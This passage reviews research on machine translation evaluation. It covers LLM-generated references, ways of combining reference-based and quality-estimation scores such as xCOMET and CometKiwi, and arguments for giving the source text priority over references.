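In *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, Cui (2025) generates a new reference for each source text. A language model translates the source, and a separate embedding model scores the output by its similarity to this translation. This uses language models for writing, which they do well, and avoids asking them for numbers, because direct scoring often produces ties and some models fail to answer at all. In an earlier study that Cui cites, Llama 2 13B returned no score for 461 of 867 Romanian–English passages.

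Cui compared the method with direct scoring on five language pairs, all into English, and the results varied widely. Gemma 7B's rank correlation with human ratings of Nepali–English translations rose from 0.333 with direct scoring to 0.560 with the method, but OpenChat 3.5's for Estonian–English fell from 0.540 to 0.234. Three of the five models did better with the method on every pair. However, one of those three comparisons was between references written by Llama 3 8B and direct scores from the older Llama 2 13B, so the newer model may explain the gain.

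A second experiment compared the method with other reference-free metrics on four language pairs. Cui reports that the method beat all of them for Ukrainian–English, but every correlation was below 0.05, and CometKiwi's for that pair was only 0.005. Correlations so close to zero for established metrics suggest a problem with the data or the calculation, and the differences between them mean little.

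Cui's method doesn't need a human reference, but it can still have reference bias. Deutsch and colleagues argued that any reference-free metric implicitly favors one translation of each source, and Cui's method makes that translation explicit. If the model mistranslates *Kater* as "tomcat" where it means "hangover", an output with the correct word will lose points. A system built on the same model would have an advantage, though Cui did not test this. Using references from several unrelated models would reduce that advantage, although models trained on similar data may share mistakes.

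### Combining scores with and without a reference

An evaluator can also keep the reference and add a QE score that doesn't depend on it. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of combining a metric with a QE counterpart built on the same language model, such as xCOMET with CometKiwi. They wanted to see whether this would stop damaged references from raising scores, especially in their test with swapped names.

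The first was the average. Let Q(h) be the QE score of output h, and r̃ the damaged version of reference r. Replacing r with r̃ changes the average by

½[M(h, r) + Q(h)] − ½[M(h, r̃) + Q(h)] = ½[M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)]

Q(h) is the same in both cases, so it cancels out and leaves half the change in M. Halving the change doesn't alter its sign, so the average rises with the damaged reference in exactly the passages where M does, and the violation rate stays the same.

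Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, but the formula also shows that averaging halves every change that the reference causes. If typing errors in the reference lower an output's score by 0.30, the average falls by only 0.15. The violation rate can't show this reduction in the influence of a bad reference.

Whether averaging the two metrics makes comparisons between systems fairer depends on the biases of both. If the reference gives system A an undeserved lead of 4 points and the QE metric gives system B an undeserved lead of 2, the average still favours A by 1 point. If both favour A, the average favours it by 3. For English–Czech in 2025, xCOMET and CometKiwi both ranked Laniqo far too high, so averaging them would not have corrected the mistake.

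The second combination was the minimum of the reference-based score and the QE score. For xCOMET, it lowered the violation rate for swapped names from 38% to 21% in passages with few names. When Q(h) is lower than both M(h, r) and M(h, r̃), the minimum is Q(h) either way, so the damaged reference can't raise it. But the reference has no effect on the result when the QE score is the minimum, as it was in 55% to 80% of passages.

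Taking the minimum also gives no protection against the more common harm, where a damaged reference unfairly lowers a good output's score. Suppose a good output has a QE score of 0.85 and a reference-based score of 0.90 with a clean reference but 0.60 with a damaged one. The damaged reference lowers the minimum from 0.85 to 0.60, but it lowers the average only from 0.875 to 0.725.

Kim and colleagues' third idea was to use the gap between the two scores, |M(h, r) − Q(h)|, to detect damaged references. They measured how well this worked by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged reference produces a larger gap than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.88 when the reference contained copied source text or had been replaced by a neighbouring sentence, but 0.52 for swapped names with xCOMET.

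The gap can grow only if M changes. Swapping names in the references hardly changed xCOMET's average score, so the gap stayed about as large as with clean references. Kim and colleagues conclude that no combination of existing scores can detect a wrong name, and that metrics need training to compare the names in the source and the output. Their evidence is weak, because the name-swapped references seem to have differed from the clean ones in much more than their names.

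In ordinary use, a large gap between the two scores could also mean that the output has unusual wording or that the QE score is wrong. An evaluator can use the gap to choose which passages to check, but not to decide which score to believe.

### Putting the source first

Gain and colleagues argue that the source should have priority whenever it conflicts with the reference. The reference can help an evaluator judge fluency or recognise one acceptable reading, but the evaluator shouldn't mark another acceptable reading wrong because it differs from the reference. They therefore want researchers to use quality estimation as the main measure of adequacy, even when references are available.

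One objection to prioritizing the source is that many metrics agree better with raters when they have a reference. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment that Gain and colleagues discuss, adding the source to a prompt with a reference even lowered agreement. They reply that leaving out the source for this reason would mean designing the evaluator around its own weakness. This is persuasive as a research goal, but for someone choosing between systems today, prioritizing the source helps only if the metric can compare it reliably with the output. In 2025, CometKiwi had the source and still agreed less with raters than a metric that received only the output.

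Gain and colleagues propose several ways to build metrics that rely more on the source. Developers could collect training ratings from bilingual people who never see a reference. They could also remove references at random during training, or include examples with a mismatched source or reference, so that the network learns which text to rely on. A metric could also score the output separately against the source and the reference. Similarly, an LLM judge could assess the output against the source before it receives the reference.

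They tested none of these and warn that they may not work. MetricX-24, which was trained on examples with and without references, still depends considerably on references.

Gain and colleagues recommend that tests of metrics measure use of the source separately from agreement with raters, and report results for each translation direction and for language pairs that don't include English. They also recommend that papers about translation systems back any claim about adequacy with a score from an evaluator that has been shown to use the source.

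Kim and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a reference-based score next to its QE counterpart. This takes only one more scoring run. If system A leads by 2 points with the reference and trails by 3 without it, readers can see that the ranking depends on the method. A single averaged score would hide this. Human raters can then concentrate on the passages where the two scores differ most.

Agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence when the metrics are closely related. In the same English–Czech contest, xCOMET and CometKiwi both ranked Claude 4 much lower than the raters did, while GPT-4.1 as a judge came close to the raters' ranking. Adding CometKiwi's score would therefore have seemed to confirm xCOMET's mistake, whereas GPT-4.1's score would have disagreed with xCOMET's and revealed the problem.
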